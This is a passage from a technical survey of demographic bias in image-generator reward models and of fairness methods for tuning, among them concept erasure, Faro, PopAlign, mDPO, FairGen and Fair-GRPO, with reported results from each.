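The filter restored most of the variety in perceived race and gender that SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 had lost in tuning. By this measure, the filter succeeds if it returns a model to roughly its original mix of people, even if that mix was skewed. The remaining loss may have occurred because the filter missed some demographic information, or because tuning on any reward would reduce variety.

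### Traces that a linear projection misses

Projecting out a difference of means gives the two groups the same average features. Any linear score then has the same average for both groups, at least over the images used to fit the probe, but other differences between them remain. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) describes removing gender from GloVe word vectors. A linear classifier identified a word's gender perfectly before the removal and far less accurately afterwards, but two non-linear classifiers still identified it with more than 90% accuracy.

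Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, call the removal of such traces largely an open problem. They look for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match, not only their averages. Removing more dimensions erases the trait more thoroughly but loses more of the other information. They tested their method on text embeddings, so how much it would degrade an image reward model is unknown.

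Demographic traces that a linear score cannot detect can still bias tuning. Even when two groups have equal average scores, tuning favours the group whose scores vary more. Removing a single gender direction fitted over many occupations may also close the average gap between women and men, while images of women still score higher for nurses and images of men for mechanics.

Image search offers some evidence that this happens with CLIP. *SANER* (2024) compares methods for debiasing CLIP by their effect on skew, which is how far the top 1,000 results for a query over-represent one gender. On the FairFace face dataset, an earlier projection method reduced the skew from 22.9 to 15.4 for adjectives and from 19.5 to 15.0 for activities, but raised it from 33.7 to 37.4 for occupations. On PATA, another dataset, the skew fell for all three kinds of query, including occupations (18.7 to 13.6). This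 evidence comes from search rather than from tuned image models, but the occupation result is relevant because the audits found reward models' largest gender gaps there.

Fein and colleagues found that some biases are much easier to project out than others. In one older reward model, removing the direction for length cut the correlation between a response's length and its score from 0.61 to 0.07. Projections also reduced biases against hedged answers and, in some models, towards answers in certain positions. Removing all three kinds of direction together lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%. For sycophancy, they found no projection that weakened the reward models' preference for agreeing with users who were wrong without also weakening it for users who were right, or causing some other loss.

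They list fairness among the biases they expect to be hard to remove linearly, but did not test this. The results on SDXL suggest that much of perceived race and gender lies along removable directions. Stereotypes may be harder to remove, because the same trait raises the score for one job and lowers it for another.

### Prompts that specify a group

For a linear score, the effect of removing one direction completely is

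r_null = w · h − (w · p)(p · h)

The subtracted term multiplies how strongly the prompt points towards a gender by how strongly the image does. It captures a stereotype when the prompt is "a nurse", but part of the user's request when the prompt is "a male nurse". Without the term, the reward is a poor measure of whether the picture shows a man, so tuning no longer improves how well images match the requested gender and may let that match decline. Qwen-Image already produced men for the prompt "a woman mover", and a filter that weakened the reward for following such requests could make this worse.

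Developers could switch the filter off for prompts that name a group. That is simple for "a Black doctor" but harder for prompts that may only imply a group, such as those with a personal name, a religious garment or a wedding in Lagos. The problem may not show up in an average prompt-following score if most test prompts are neutral, so the check should use prompts that specify a group, especially one that differs from the generator's default.

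### Correcting a score for attractiveness

Mannering and colleagues adjust the score itself and leave the features alone. Their aim is that looks should affect the score only if the prompt asks about them. With S for the original score and A for the attractiveness that a separate model predicts, the adjusted score is

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

They choose the two constants (β₀ has nothing to do with the KL weight β) to minimise

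‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the adjusted score close to the original. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the adjusted score, which is zero when knowing one gives no information about the other. If attractive faces score too high, β₀ is negative and lowers their scores.

To test the method, Mannering and colleagues generated 10,000 images with each of five models, using prompts that did not mention attractiveness. For each pair of generator and reward model, they fitted the constants on 1,000 images and measured the correlation between attractiveness and score on the other 9,000.

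| Reward model | FLUX.2 | LongCat-Image | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.24 → 0.03 | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.08 | 0.25 → 0.11 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.10 → −0.01 | 0.26 → 0.06 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.29 → 0.07 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| HPSv3 | 0.09 → −0.01 | 0.25 → 0.11 | 0.35 → 0.09 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.17 → 0.04 |
| MPS | 0.07 → 0.00 | 0.21 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.02 | 0.31 → 0.00 |

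How much correlation remains between attractiveness and score depends partly on the choice of λ, which Mannering and colleagues set to eight times the variance of the scores. If attractiveness and score were jointly normal, and the first term were an average over images, that setting would leave about a fifth of a modest correlation. A larger λ would remove more of it but change the scores more.

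The correction takes little compute and clearly works on existing images, which makes it useful for evaluation. Its value for tuning is less certain, because Mannering and colleagues did not tune a generator on the adjusted scores. The constants differ between generators, and tuning changes the generator, so a correction fitted at the start may be wrong by the end. The correction also depends on the attractiveness predictor. If the predictor underrates the looks of one ethnic group, too little is deducted from that group's pictures and they score too high. Mannering and colleagues call the correction a partial remedy.

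### Collecting preferences differently

Mannering and colleagues think their finding about the wording of instructions is more durable than the correction because it concerns how the bias enters the data. Participants who spent longer on the survey tended to show less of this bias, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

Having annotators describe and rate images before ranking them, as in ImageRewardDB, may similarly help by slowing them down and drawing their attention to quality. Mannering and colleagues suggest testing different wordings, time controls and separate ratings for separate qualities. They did not try telling participants to ignore the looks of the person shown, which is an obvious next experiment.

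After their audit of race and gender, Abdel Magid and colleagues also call for better data collection. However, new instructions can't correct comparisons that people have already made, and annotators may be unable to set aside a preference they don't notice. These limits are a reason to constrain the reward model as it learns from imperfect data.

### Training under a fairness constraint

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add such a constraint to the usual Bradley-Terry training. They tested the method, Faro, on language models and US census employment records but not on image generators, so their definitions need some adaptation for images.

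Each comparison in their data carries a sensitive attribute S, such as gender or race, which may describe the person the prompt is about or the person using the model. For each group i, Faro computes the average probability that the reward model gives to the answer people chose:

q_i = average of σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over comparisons with S = i

Demographic parity requires these averages to differ by no more than a tolerance γ. Equalised odds requires the averages to be similar among the comparisons the reward model ranks correctly, and also among those it ranks wrongly. Choi and colleagues use "counterfactual fairness" to mean that the averages are similar within each level of an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age in an educational setting.

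Training then solves

min over the reward model, max over λ ≥ 0, of [preference loss + λ × constraint violation]

Suppose the average probability is 0.75 for one group and 0.60 for another, and the tolerance is 0.05. The gap of 0.15 violates the constraint, so λ rises and increases the penalty until the reward model narrows the gap. To save computation, Faro compares every group with one reference group instead of comparing all possible pairs.

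These definitions would not by themselves stop an image reward model from preferring pictures of men. If S is the rater's race, demographic parity means that the model predicts the choices of Black and White raters with equal confidence. A model could meet this condition while correctly predicting that both groups prefer pictures of White people. A closer equivalent for images would use matched pictures of two groups under a neutral prompt and require the model to prefer each group with an average probability of one half. Choi and colleagues did not test this version.

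*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) offers a looser alternative. It adds a fairness measure to the reward model's objective or multiplies the objective by that measure, without setting an explicit limit on the gap between groups.

For the language-model experiments, Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a preference dataset that records people's demographics. They then measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers. On questions where the text gave too little information to answer, demographic parity reduced Gemma-2-2B's bias score from 14.73 to 6.81, and accuracy changed little (63.9% to 63.2%). For Phi-3-Mini and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the version conditioned on another attribute worked best, reducing the scores from 11.91 to 9.01 and from 11.44 to 8.04, respectively. These experiments mainly used the reward to choose among given answers or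 to rerank samples, so they provide little evidence about heavy tuning.

### Does fairness pass from the reward to the tuned model?

Choi and colleagues also offer a theorem. Take two generators tuned from the same original model with the same β, one on a Faro reward and the other on an ordinary reward. The theorem states that

disparity(tuned on fair reward) ≤ disparity(tuned on ordinary reward) + ε

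where ε is a small allowance for imperfect training of the reward model. Their proof starts from the exact solution, in which a larger gap in reward produces a larger change in relative probability. They conclude that a smaller gap between groups in the reward cannot produce a larger disparity in the tuned model.

As applied to who appears in images, that conclusion holds if the original model is balanced or is skewed in the same direction as the reward, but fails if the two are skewed in opposite directions. Suppose the original model shows men in 90% of its images, β is 0.1, and an ordinary reward scores women 0.22 higher. Tuning multiplies the odds of a man, 9 to 1, by exp(−2.2), or about 0.11, which gives an even split. A perfectly fair reward would leave men at 90%, so the biased reward produces the more balanced generator in this case.

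Another of their results limits how much fairness can deteriorate:

disparity(tuned) ≤ disparity(original) + √(2 × KL)

The bound is valid but loose, because at a KL divergence of 0.5 the added term is already 1, which allows a change from perfect balance to the complete exclusion of a group. Choi and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off that a large β preserves the original model's bias along with its abilities.

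A neutral reward can therefore stop tuning from adding a demographic preference, but it does not reward the generator for correcting the skew it started with. It may not prevent every new shift either. If HPSv2.1 moved the video model towards women mainly by scoring smoother, younger faces higher, removing the gender direction alone would leave much of that incentive in place.

Reducing the original skew takes a different kind of intervention. *FairImagen* (2025) edits the prompt's embedding inside the generator, which can change the output without tuning. Developers can also deliberately bias the reward in the opposite direction.

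### Counter-biased preference data

Cai and colleagues chose a deliberately biased reward for their video model because they expected a neutral one to reinforce the model's strong skew towards men. Under the exact solution, a neutral reward would only preserve that skew, although a general loss of variety could still make it worse.

They built the datasets for two deliberately biased rewards, one preferring women and the other men, from the FLUX pictures in their audit. For each of 42 activities and seven ethnic groups, they paired each of 100 pictures of men with each of 100 pictures of women, for a total of 2.94 million pairs. Both datasets also include 537,660 ordinary comparisons from HPDv2, to add images without faces.

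The reward that preferred women made the videos more balanced by gender overall, but the effect varied with the ethnicity named in the prompt. The share of men fell from 86% to a nearly balanced 55% in videos of East Asian people, but only from 89% to 70% in videos of Black people.

Cai and colleagues propose adjusting the mixture of labels until the output is balanced, though they did not try it. The exact solution gives a rough idea of the mixture required. If pictures of men win a share s of otherwise equal comparisons, the Bradley-Terry gap is log(s/(1 − s)). To bring a generator from 90% men to 50%, this gap has to equal −β log 9, so

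s = 1 / (1 + 9^β)

Men should win 10% of the comparisons with β = 1 and about 45% with β = 0.1. Always labelling the woman as the winner is far more extreme than either, and the gap stays finite only because training is limited.

The right mixture depends on the generator as well as on β. A reward that balances a model whose images initially show 90% men would reduce the share of men to under 5% in a model that starts at 30%. The correction would also have to vary by prompt, since a generator that shows too many male engineers may show too few male nurses. The method can also increase bias. Reversing the labels worsened the skew towards men, and Cai and colleagues warn that others could use the method to exclude a group on purpose.

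## Preferences over sets of images instead of single images

Counter-biased labels push a generator towards one group, but they don't specify the right mix. Someone who wants half of the engineers a generator depicts to be women can't express that by choosing between one picture of a man and one of a woman. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, use this example to argue that some preferences exist only between groups of images. A person may have no reason to prefer a picture of a female software engineer to one of a male engineer, but may still prefer a mixed set of six engineers to a set of six men.

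### Why scores for single images do not favour a mixture

Suppose a generator shows women in a share p of its images for some prompt, and images of women and men have average scores r_w and r_m. The expected reward is

p × r_w + (1 − p) × r_m = r_m + p × (r_w − r_m)

The expected reward is a straight line in p. It is highest at p = 1, where every image shows a woman, if images of women score higher, and at p = 0, where every image shows a man, if images of men do. If the scores are equal, the line is flat, and a generator that shows only men gets the same expected reward as a balanced one. No values of r_w and r_m give a mix of women and men a higher expected reward than both extremes. With more groups, the expected reward is still the sum of each group's share multiplied by its score, so the same argument applies.

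When several outputs tie for the highest reward, infinitely many distributions achieve the maximum expected reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that a KL penalty then selects the one that keeps the original model's proportions, so any existing skew remains. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that weakening the penalty does not help, because its coefficient β only scales differences in reward, and tied outputs have none.

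Training can even increase the skew between equally scored groups. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* analyses a simple model that picks outcomes directly, and finds that the ratio between outcomes i and j changes as

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a is an outcome's advantage, its score minus the average score. Suppose 60% of the images are good pictures of men, 10% are good pictures of women and 30% are defective, with scores of 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.7, so both kinds of good picture have an advantage of 0.3. The log-ratio of men to women nevertheless grows at a rate of 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.15, because training reinforces the common outcome more often. The growth slows as defective images become rare. The paper's experiments used grid puzzles, language models and molecule generators, so the size of the effect in image generators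 is unknown.

A reward for sets of images does not have to be linear in the proportion of men the generator produces. Suppose people look at two images at a time and prefer a man and a woman to two men or two women. If each image independently shows a man with probability p and a woman otherwise, the generator produces a mixed pair with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.18 for a 90/10 split and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at an even split.

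### A fixed bonus for each group

Single-image scores can still produce a chosen mixture if the KL penalty stops the shift at the right place. A score advantage of Δ multiplies a group's odds by exp(Δ/β). If group g has a share p_g in the original model and a target share t_g, developers can add this bonus to the score of every image of that group:

b_g = β × log(t_g/p_g)

The tuned share is then proportional to p_g × exp(b_g/β) = p_g × (t_g/p_g) = t_g, which is the target. For a model that starts with 90% men, an even target and β = 0.05, images of men receive a bonus of −0.029 and images of women +0.080, a gap of about 0.11. Cai and colleagues propose adjusting the mixture of labels until the output is balanced, which would in effect train this gap into the reward model. If the preference score already favours one group, the bonus also has to cancel that advantage.

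The bonus depends on the original shares, which differ from prompt to prompt, and measuring them takes many images. The count of six women in 100 SDXL images of doctors is compatible with a true share of about 3% to 12%. A bonus calculated for 6% would bring women to 33% of the images if the true share were 3%, and to 68% if it were 12%. For "engineer", where the count was zero, the formula gives no finite bonus.

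GX-Chen and colleagues apply the same principle to individual outputs. They raise the reward of good but unlikely outputs until these are as probable as common good outputs under the target distribution. This works for language models and chemical language models, which can compute the probability of each output. A diffusion model can't readily compute the probability of a finished image, and making individual images equally likely would not make groups of people appear equally often.

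### How PopAlign builds its sets

Li and colleagues presented PopAlign at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, and Wang and colleagues independently developed their set-based method the same year. SDXL would produce almost equally skewed sets from one neutral prompt, so the obvious way to collect preferences over sets, generating several and asking people to choose, would offer them little choice. If 6% of the doctors it generates are women, a set of ten contains exactly five women about once in 7,000 tries.

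PopAlign therefore makes the balanced sets on purpose. Li and colleagues used ChatGPT to write 300 neutral prompts, such as "a botanist cataloging plant species in a dense forest". The winning set comes from versions of the prompt that name a group, such as "Asian male engineer", drawn from two genders and six racial groups. The losing set comes from the neutral prompt itself. They generated ten images for each prompt that named a group and 100 for each neutral prompt. They then used a face detector and a classifier to check that the people matched the prompts, and dropped pairs of sets that failed or were ambiguous. Images of astronauts often failed because helmets hid their faces.

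Both sets carry the neutral prompt as their caption during training, so the generator learns to respond to "engineer" with the kind of picture it used to produce for "Asian male engineer". The winning and losing pictures may differ in more than the mix of people, because naming a group in the prompt can also change the clothes or setting, or exaggerate the features the classifier uses. Training would carry those changes over to neutral prompts.

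### From a preference between sets to a loss on single images

PopAlign starts from the Bradley-Terry model, with a set of images X in place of a single image:

P(X_w beats X_l) = σ(r(X_w, c) − r(X_l, c))

As in DPO, the generator's own probabilities take the place of the reward. The generator makes each image independently, so the probability of a set is the product of the probabilities of its images, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

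r(X, c) = β × Σ log[π_θ(x_i | c)/π_ref(x_i | c)] + a constant

This step removes the main advantage of judging sets, because the formula can't rank a mixed set above both an all-male and an all-female one. If replacing one man with a woman raises the sum, replacing the next man raises it too. The score again changes linearly with the number of women, and any balance in the result has to come from how the researchers built the data.

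Computing the sum for whole sets at every update is expensive, so Li and colleagues maximise a lower bound that handles one image at a time. (Their appendix prints the last inequality the wrong way round, but the bound holds.) The new objective is the average of

log σ(γ × β′ × [log(π_θ(x | c)/π_ref(x | c)) − μ])

where γ is +1 for an image from a winning set and −1 for one from a losing set. The constant β′ is proportional to β, and μ is the average log-ratio in the current batch. In practice the method evaluates the ratio at a single denoising step. Training makes pictures from winning sets more likely and pictures from losing sets less likely.

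Pictures of men appear in both kinds of set, so the two effects partly cancel. Suppose the losing sets contain 90% men and the winning sets 50%. Then the ratio of pictures from winning sets to pictures from losing sets is 5 to 9 for men and 5 to 1 for women. In an idealised model that can set each group's share freely, the best fit makes β′ times the bracket equal to the logarithm of these ratios, which is log(5/9) for men and log(5/1) for women. These differ by log 9, so with β′ = 1 the odds of a picture showing a man fall from 9:1 to 1:1.

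PopAlign thus learns the fixed bonus from examples, and nobody has to count the original shares for each prompt because the losing images provide them. The result still depends on the penalty. The same data would leave 75% men with β′ = 2 and 10% with β′ = 0.5. Li and colleagues likewise found that a larger β left more of the imbalance but protected image quality.

The bound discards the grouping of images into sets, so the loss depends only on whether each image came from a winning or a losing set. An all-male winning set and an all-female winning set would therefore train the generator exactly as two mixed winning sets would. The bound is also loosest when the images in a set contribute unequal amounts, as they do in a mixed set.

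### A test with three bell curves

Li and colleagues tried the loss on a one-dimensional distribution made of three Gaussians, or bell curves, before applying it to images. The left curve, with 67% of the probability, represented a common group, and the right curve, with 9%, represented a rare group. The middle curve, with the remaining 24%, represented unrelated content such as trees or buildings. The preference data contained no samples from the middle curve.

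PopAlign balanced the two outer curves and kept the middle one, which represents trees. Supervised tuning, which trains only on the winning examples, also balanced the outer curves but lost the middle one. It maximises the probability of the winning examples, so it moves probability away from trees, which are not among them. PopAlign measures change relative to the original model and has no term that rewards moving probability away from content missing from both sets. The difference is probably larger here than in a real generator, which can use the prompt to separate engineers from trees.

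### Results on SDXL

The main test used 100 new neutral prompts, with 100 images for each. Li and colleagues report a discrepancy score, which is the distance between a classifier's average group probabilities and the ideal ones, so lower is better. They compared PopAlign with supervised tuning on the winning sets, and also applied PopAlign to a version of SDXL already tuned with DPO on ordinary preferences.

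| Model | Gender discrepancy | Race discrepancy | HPS | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.417 | 0.666 | 25.2 | 28.2 |
| Supervised tuning | 0.307 | 0.471 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| PopAlign | 0.184 | 0.258 | 25.9 | 28.2 |
| DPO | 0.294 | 0.642 | 34.6 | 31.5 |
| DPO, then PopAlign | 0.189 | 0.331 | 33.2 | 31.4 |

If the ideal is an even split, a gender discrepancy of 0.417 means that about 79% of the images show one gender, and 0.184 means that about 63% do. PopAlign therefore reduced the gap by more than half. If the researchers averaged over all 10,000 images at once, as the formula suggests, opposite skews in different jobs could cancel each other out.

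Supervised tuning changed the shares less and badly weakened the match between images and prompts, as measured by CLIP. CADS and Dynamic-CFG, two sampling methods that add variety without training, reduced the race discrepancy only to 0.641 and 0.552. Adding general variety is evidently less effective than using a signal about people.

Ordinary DPO reduced the gender discrepancy by almost a third but barely changed the racial one. Single-image preferences can therefore move a generator closer to balance if they happen to favour the groups it under-represents, but nothing in them would stop the shift at an even split.

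PopAlign had modest side effects. When the prompt named a gender and race, SDXL matched it in 99.8% of images, PopAlign in 98.0% and supervised tuning in 95.1%. On prompts written by Pick-a-Pic's users, PopAlign's HPS was 35.4, against 36.2 for SDXL. Giving the winning images more influence during training lowered the discrepancies to 0.170 and 0.222, but HPS on the neutral prompts fell from 25.9 to 23.7. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranks images of White people highest, so part of a drop in HPS could reflect the change in who appears in the images, although the CLIP score fell as well.

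### Whose preference the sets record

Li and colleagues mention human labellers in their introduction as one source of the preference data, but the procedure they describe uses prompts and a classifier to determine which set is preferred. The "preference" is the researchers' own decision that a set with equal numbers of each group should rank above the generator's default. This is a legitimate way to specify a goal, but it is not evidence of which sets people would choose.

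In an appendix, Li and colleagues sketch how people could judge sets of images. A judge would start with one set and see its images replaced one at a time, keeping each change that made the set fairer and undoing the others. Human judges could also assess traits that the classifier cannot label, such as non-binary gender. Li and colleagues left this for future work because finding qualified judges and collecting enough data would cost too much.

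Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk evaluated the finished model by comparing sets of five images from SDXL and PopAlign, with three workers for each comparison. They generally chose PopAlign's set as "more diverse and fair" and rated the two models about equal in quality. They were instructed to consider variety in colour and subject matter as well as race and gender, so their answers confirm that people could see the added variety, but not that they would rather have received those sets.

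### How much the comparison of sets adds

Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether comparing sets helps. Their method, mDPO, averages the log-ratios of the images in each set inside the sigmoid. For each of 40 occupations, the winning set had six images, one for every combination of two genders and three races, and the losing set came from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They tuned the same model with mDPO, with DPO on single pairs drawn from these sets, and with supervised training on the winning sets.

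They measured the results on ten other occupations with the Simpson index, 1 − Σ p_g², which is the chance that two randomly drawn images show different groups. Its maximum is 0.5 for two genders and 0.67 for three races.

| Training | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Supervised tuning | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| DPO on single pairs | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| mDPO on sets of six | 0.353 | 0.516 |

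Comparing sets gave the best result, but supervised tuning and single-pair DPO each achieved between 71% and 86% of that improvement. Most of the benefit therefore came from the balanced pictures, regardless of the training method. Because the test covered only ten occupations, the ranking of the methods is less certain than the finding that all three helped.

Pairs of single images can train a model towards balance, even though a choice between two images can't express it, because the pairs can be drawn from pools with different gender proportions. If winners come from a pool with equal numbers of men and women and losers from one with 90% men, an image of a woman is preferred to one of a man in 45% of pairs, the reverse happens in 5%, and the rest show two people of the same gender. The 9-to-1 ratio determines how large a correction DPO makes. An annotator choosing freely between a male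 and a female engineer can't produce that ratio without knowing the generator's shares of men and women.

Sets may help partly because they reduce noise. In a separate experiment on language models, Wang and colleagues found that comparing several answers at once helped when the preference labels were unreliable, but had no clear advantage when GPT-4o labelled each comparison. In the example above, half of the single pairs carry no information about gender, whereas almost every comparison of six images carries some.

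mDPO also inherits the straight line, because it averages single-image terms. If every winning set contains more women than the losing set it beats, making women more likely always improves the fit, even past an even split. The penalty and the length of training then determine where the shares end up. In this experiment they stopped short of balance. The index of 0.353 corresponds to a 77/23 split, if every occupation were equally skewed.

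Other methods use "group" in a different sense. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) also applies the Bradley-Terry model to groups of images, but it defines a group's reward as a weighted sum of its members' rewards, so the mix of people in the group adds nothing beyond the images' individual rewards.

### Preference pairs for medical images

Fairness in synthetic medical images is partly a different problem. A developer who needs more pictures of skin disease on dark skin can request them, and so controls how often each group appears. The pictures also have to show the disease correctly in every group. Psoriasis, for example, often looks greyish or violet on darker skin and salmon pink on lighter skin. A choice between two images can express this kind of fairness, because each image can be checked for correctness on its own.

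*FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such choices to tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 on skin photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. Physicians saw two images with a prompt such as "Age above 75, Demented" and picked the one that better matched features of the disease, such as a shrunken cortex. The prompt fixed the demographic group and the disease for both images, so the physicians could judge clinical accuracy but could not express a preference for a balanced mix of patients.

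FairGen gets its balance from other components. It shows the generator rare combinations of group and disease more often and adds a loss term that compares the model's predictions for different classes. The developers then generate extra images for scarce combinations. When they train a diagnostic classifier on the real and synthetic images, they give more weight to groups on which the classifier performs badly.

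On skin images, where dark skin made up 10.6% of the original data, the classifier's demographic parity gap fell from 18.22 to 4.51. Its equal opportunity gap, the difference between groups in how reliably it detects disease, fell from 7.56 to 2.70. The gains were less consistent elsewhere. On chest X-rays, the equal opportunity gap was larger with FairGen (0.49) than with images from ordinary Stable Diffusion (0.43). The whole system was tested together, so these results can't separate the effect of the physicians' choices from that of resampling and reweighting.

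In a separate blinded review, an expert compared 20 pairs of generated and real images for each image type. The generated image better matched the disease in 85% of the skin pairs, 55% of the X-ray pairs (11 of 20, close to chance) and 25% of the brain-scan pairs. The skin result is encouraging, but generated images that look more typical of a disease than real patients' photographs may exaggerate the textbook signs, and a classifier trained on them could miss milder cases. The single rate for all skin images also does not show whether the disease was as recognisable on dark skin as on light skin.

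## Rewards that pay for demographic balance

PopAlign and mDPO learn from balanced sets of images prepared before training. A generator can also learn balance from its own output. During training, it makes a batch of images for one prompt, a classifier labels the people in them, and a formula turns the mix of labels into a reward. Because the reward depends on the whole batch, it can favour a mixture, unlike a reward that scores each image separately. The same picture of a man can receive a low reward in a batch of men and a high one in a batch of women. The main difficulty is deciding how much credit each image should get for the balance of its batch.

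### One score for sixteen images

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, used an early reward of this kind to tune Stable Diffusion 2. Their prompts were machine-written captions for photographs of people on Pinterest, without the captions that mentioned race or ethnicity. The model generated 16 images for each prompt, and a classifier sorted them into four skin-tone groups. If s_a is the share of images in group a, the reward is

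R = −√(Σ (s_a − 1/4)²)

A batch with four images in each group earns the maximum, 0, and a batch with all 16 in one group earns −0.87.

All 16 images in a batch receive the same reward. If a batch shows 13 light-skinned people and 3 dark-skinned people, and the batches for other prompts are even more skewed, training makes all 16 images more likely, including the 13 of light-skinned people. It takes many batches to distinguish the images that improve balance from the rest. Chance adds more noise, since even a perfectly balanced generator would split 16 images evenly among four groups in only 1.5% of batches.

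The method still worked to some extent, reducing the distance from an even split (the reward without its minus sign) from 0.556 to 0.453 on portraits of 100 occupations. The researchers also tuned the same model on ImageReward alone, and on a combination of ImageReward, skin-tone balance and an object-detection reward.

| Reward used for tuning | ImageReward score | Distance from an even skin-tone split |
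|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.273 | 0.567 |
| ImageReward | 0.783 | 0.659 |
| Skin-tone balance | 0.093 | 0.479 |
| All three together | 0.701 | 0.499 |

Tuning on ImageReward alone worsened the demographic skew, and tuning on balance alone made the images less appealing. Training on both kept 84% of the ImageReward gain and 77% of the balance gain, so the two aims conflicted much less than the separate runs suggested.

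Other researchers had less success with reinforcement learning at the time. In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), He, Xue and colleagues tried a policy gradient, the basic technique behind DDPO and GRPO. It converged slowly and to a poor result, so they replaced it with a method that aligns the output distribution step by step.

### Matching a batch to target shares

A batch gives a much clearer signal if each image has its own target. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2024) sets such targets without reinforcement learning. In its distributional alignment loss, a classifier first estimates the probability that each face in the batch belongs to each group. The method then draws one label per image at random from the target distribution, such as half men and half women, and assigns the labels so that the classifier's probabilities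 would have to change as little as possible in total (an optimal transport problem). Averaging over many draws gives each image a most likely label and a confidence in that label. Training pushes each image towards its label and skips images with low confidence.

Suppose a batch shows 12 men and 4 women, and the target is an even split. On average, eight of the 16 labels are "woman". These labels go first to the four women, then to the men whom the classifier rates as most like women. The number of "woman" labels varies from draw to draw, so the confidence in that label falls from 96% for the first of these men to 60% for the fourth. With a threshold of 80%, training would push only the first two to become women.

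The loss passes the classifier's gradient back through the denoising steps. Shen and colleagues found that the exact gradient was too large and erratic to train on, and solved this by dropping the terms that link one step to another. To protect the images, one further loss keeps each image similar to the original model's image from the same noise, and another keeps faces close to photographs of real faces.

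Shen and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. They measured bias as the average difference between the shares of any two groups. When they balanced gender and race together, the gender gap fell from 0.67 to 0.16, roughly from an 83/17 split to 58/42. The gap between four racial groups fell from 0.42 to 0.09, and the images matched their prompts as well as before. The effect was weaker on 40 prompts in other styles, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting", where the gender gap fell from 0.60 to 0.32 and the racial gap from 0.39 to 0.30.

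Balancing gender and race also reduced the share of older people in the images from 20.2% to 14.7%, although the loss did not include age. Shen and colleagues then added a target of 25% older people and reached 24.8%, with much less variation between occupations. They applied the age target within each combination of gender and race. Otherwise, the model could have met it by making, for example, the white women young and the Black men old.

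### Paying more for scarce groups

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, returned to reinforcement learning with a method called Fair-GRPO, which gives every image its own reward. The model generates 20 images for a prompt, and classifiers label each person's gender (two categories), age (three) and race (five). If N_k of the N images fall in category k, each image in that category earns

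r_k = log((N − N_k)/N_k)

In a batch of 12 images of men and 4 of women, each image of a man gets a reward of log(4/12) = −1.10 and each image of a woman gets log(12/4) = +1.10. At eight of each, every reward is zero. If women outnumber men, the signs reverse, so the reward always favours the minority in the batch. A fixed bonus for images of women would need to be set according to the generator's original shares of men and women, and could still overshoot.

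With more than two categories, the formula no longer gives zero when the categories are balanced. If 20 images divide evenly among five racial groups, every image gets a reward of log(16/4) = 1.39. Fair-GRPO therefore subtracts the average of r_k over the categories. It then clips the result to between −5 and +5 so that a very rare category can't dominate the update. Finally, it adds up the rewards for gender, age and race.

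The rest of the algorithm is close to ordinary GRPO. It subtracts the prompt's running average reward from each reward, divides by the running standard deviation, and updates the generator with a KL penalty (β = 0.05).

Fair-GRPO balances each attribute separately. If half of the images showed young women and half showed elderly men, the gender reward would be zero for every image because the genders are balanced, and nothing would encourage the model to show elderly women. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest balancing combinations of attributes in future.

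They also give a version for unequal targets, though they did not test it. The reward becomes log(N p_k/N_k), where p_k is the desired share of category k. With a target of 75% men, a batch of 12 men and 4 women would get a reward of zero.

### Results for Fair-GRPO

Chen and colleagues measure fairness with a "bias index" that, despite its name, is higher for a fairer model. The index is the geometric mean of two parts. The first is the normalised entropy of gender, age and race on neutral prompts, combined by a geometric mean so that a good result on one attribute can't hide a bad one on another. The second applies the same measure to prompts containing one of nine loaded words, such as "a professional person" or "a poor person", and takes a value near the bottom of the nine results.

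| Model | Bias index | CLIP score | PickScore | Aesthetic score | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.521 | 0.229 | 0.212 | 5.79 | 143.3 |
| with Fair-GRPO | 0.677 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 5.76 | 135.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.655 | 0.220 | 0.208 | 5.79 | 165.4 |
| with Fair-GRPO | 0.788 | 0.224 | 0.207 | 5.76 | 134.5 |

Balance improved on both models, and the quality scores barely changed. FID, which measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, improved (lower is better). Chen and colleagues interpret this as a gain in realism. But their real images came mainly from face datasets they had chosen for demographic balance, so a generator could lower its FID just by showing a more balanced mix of people.

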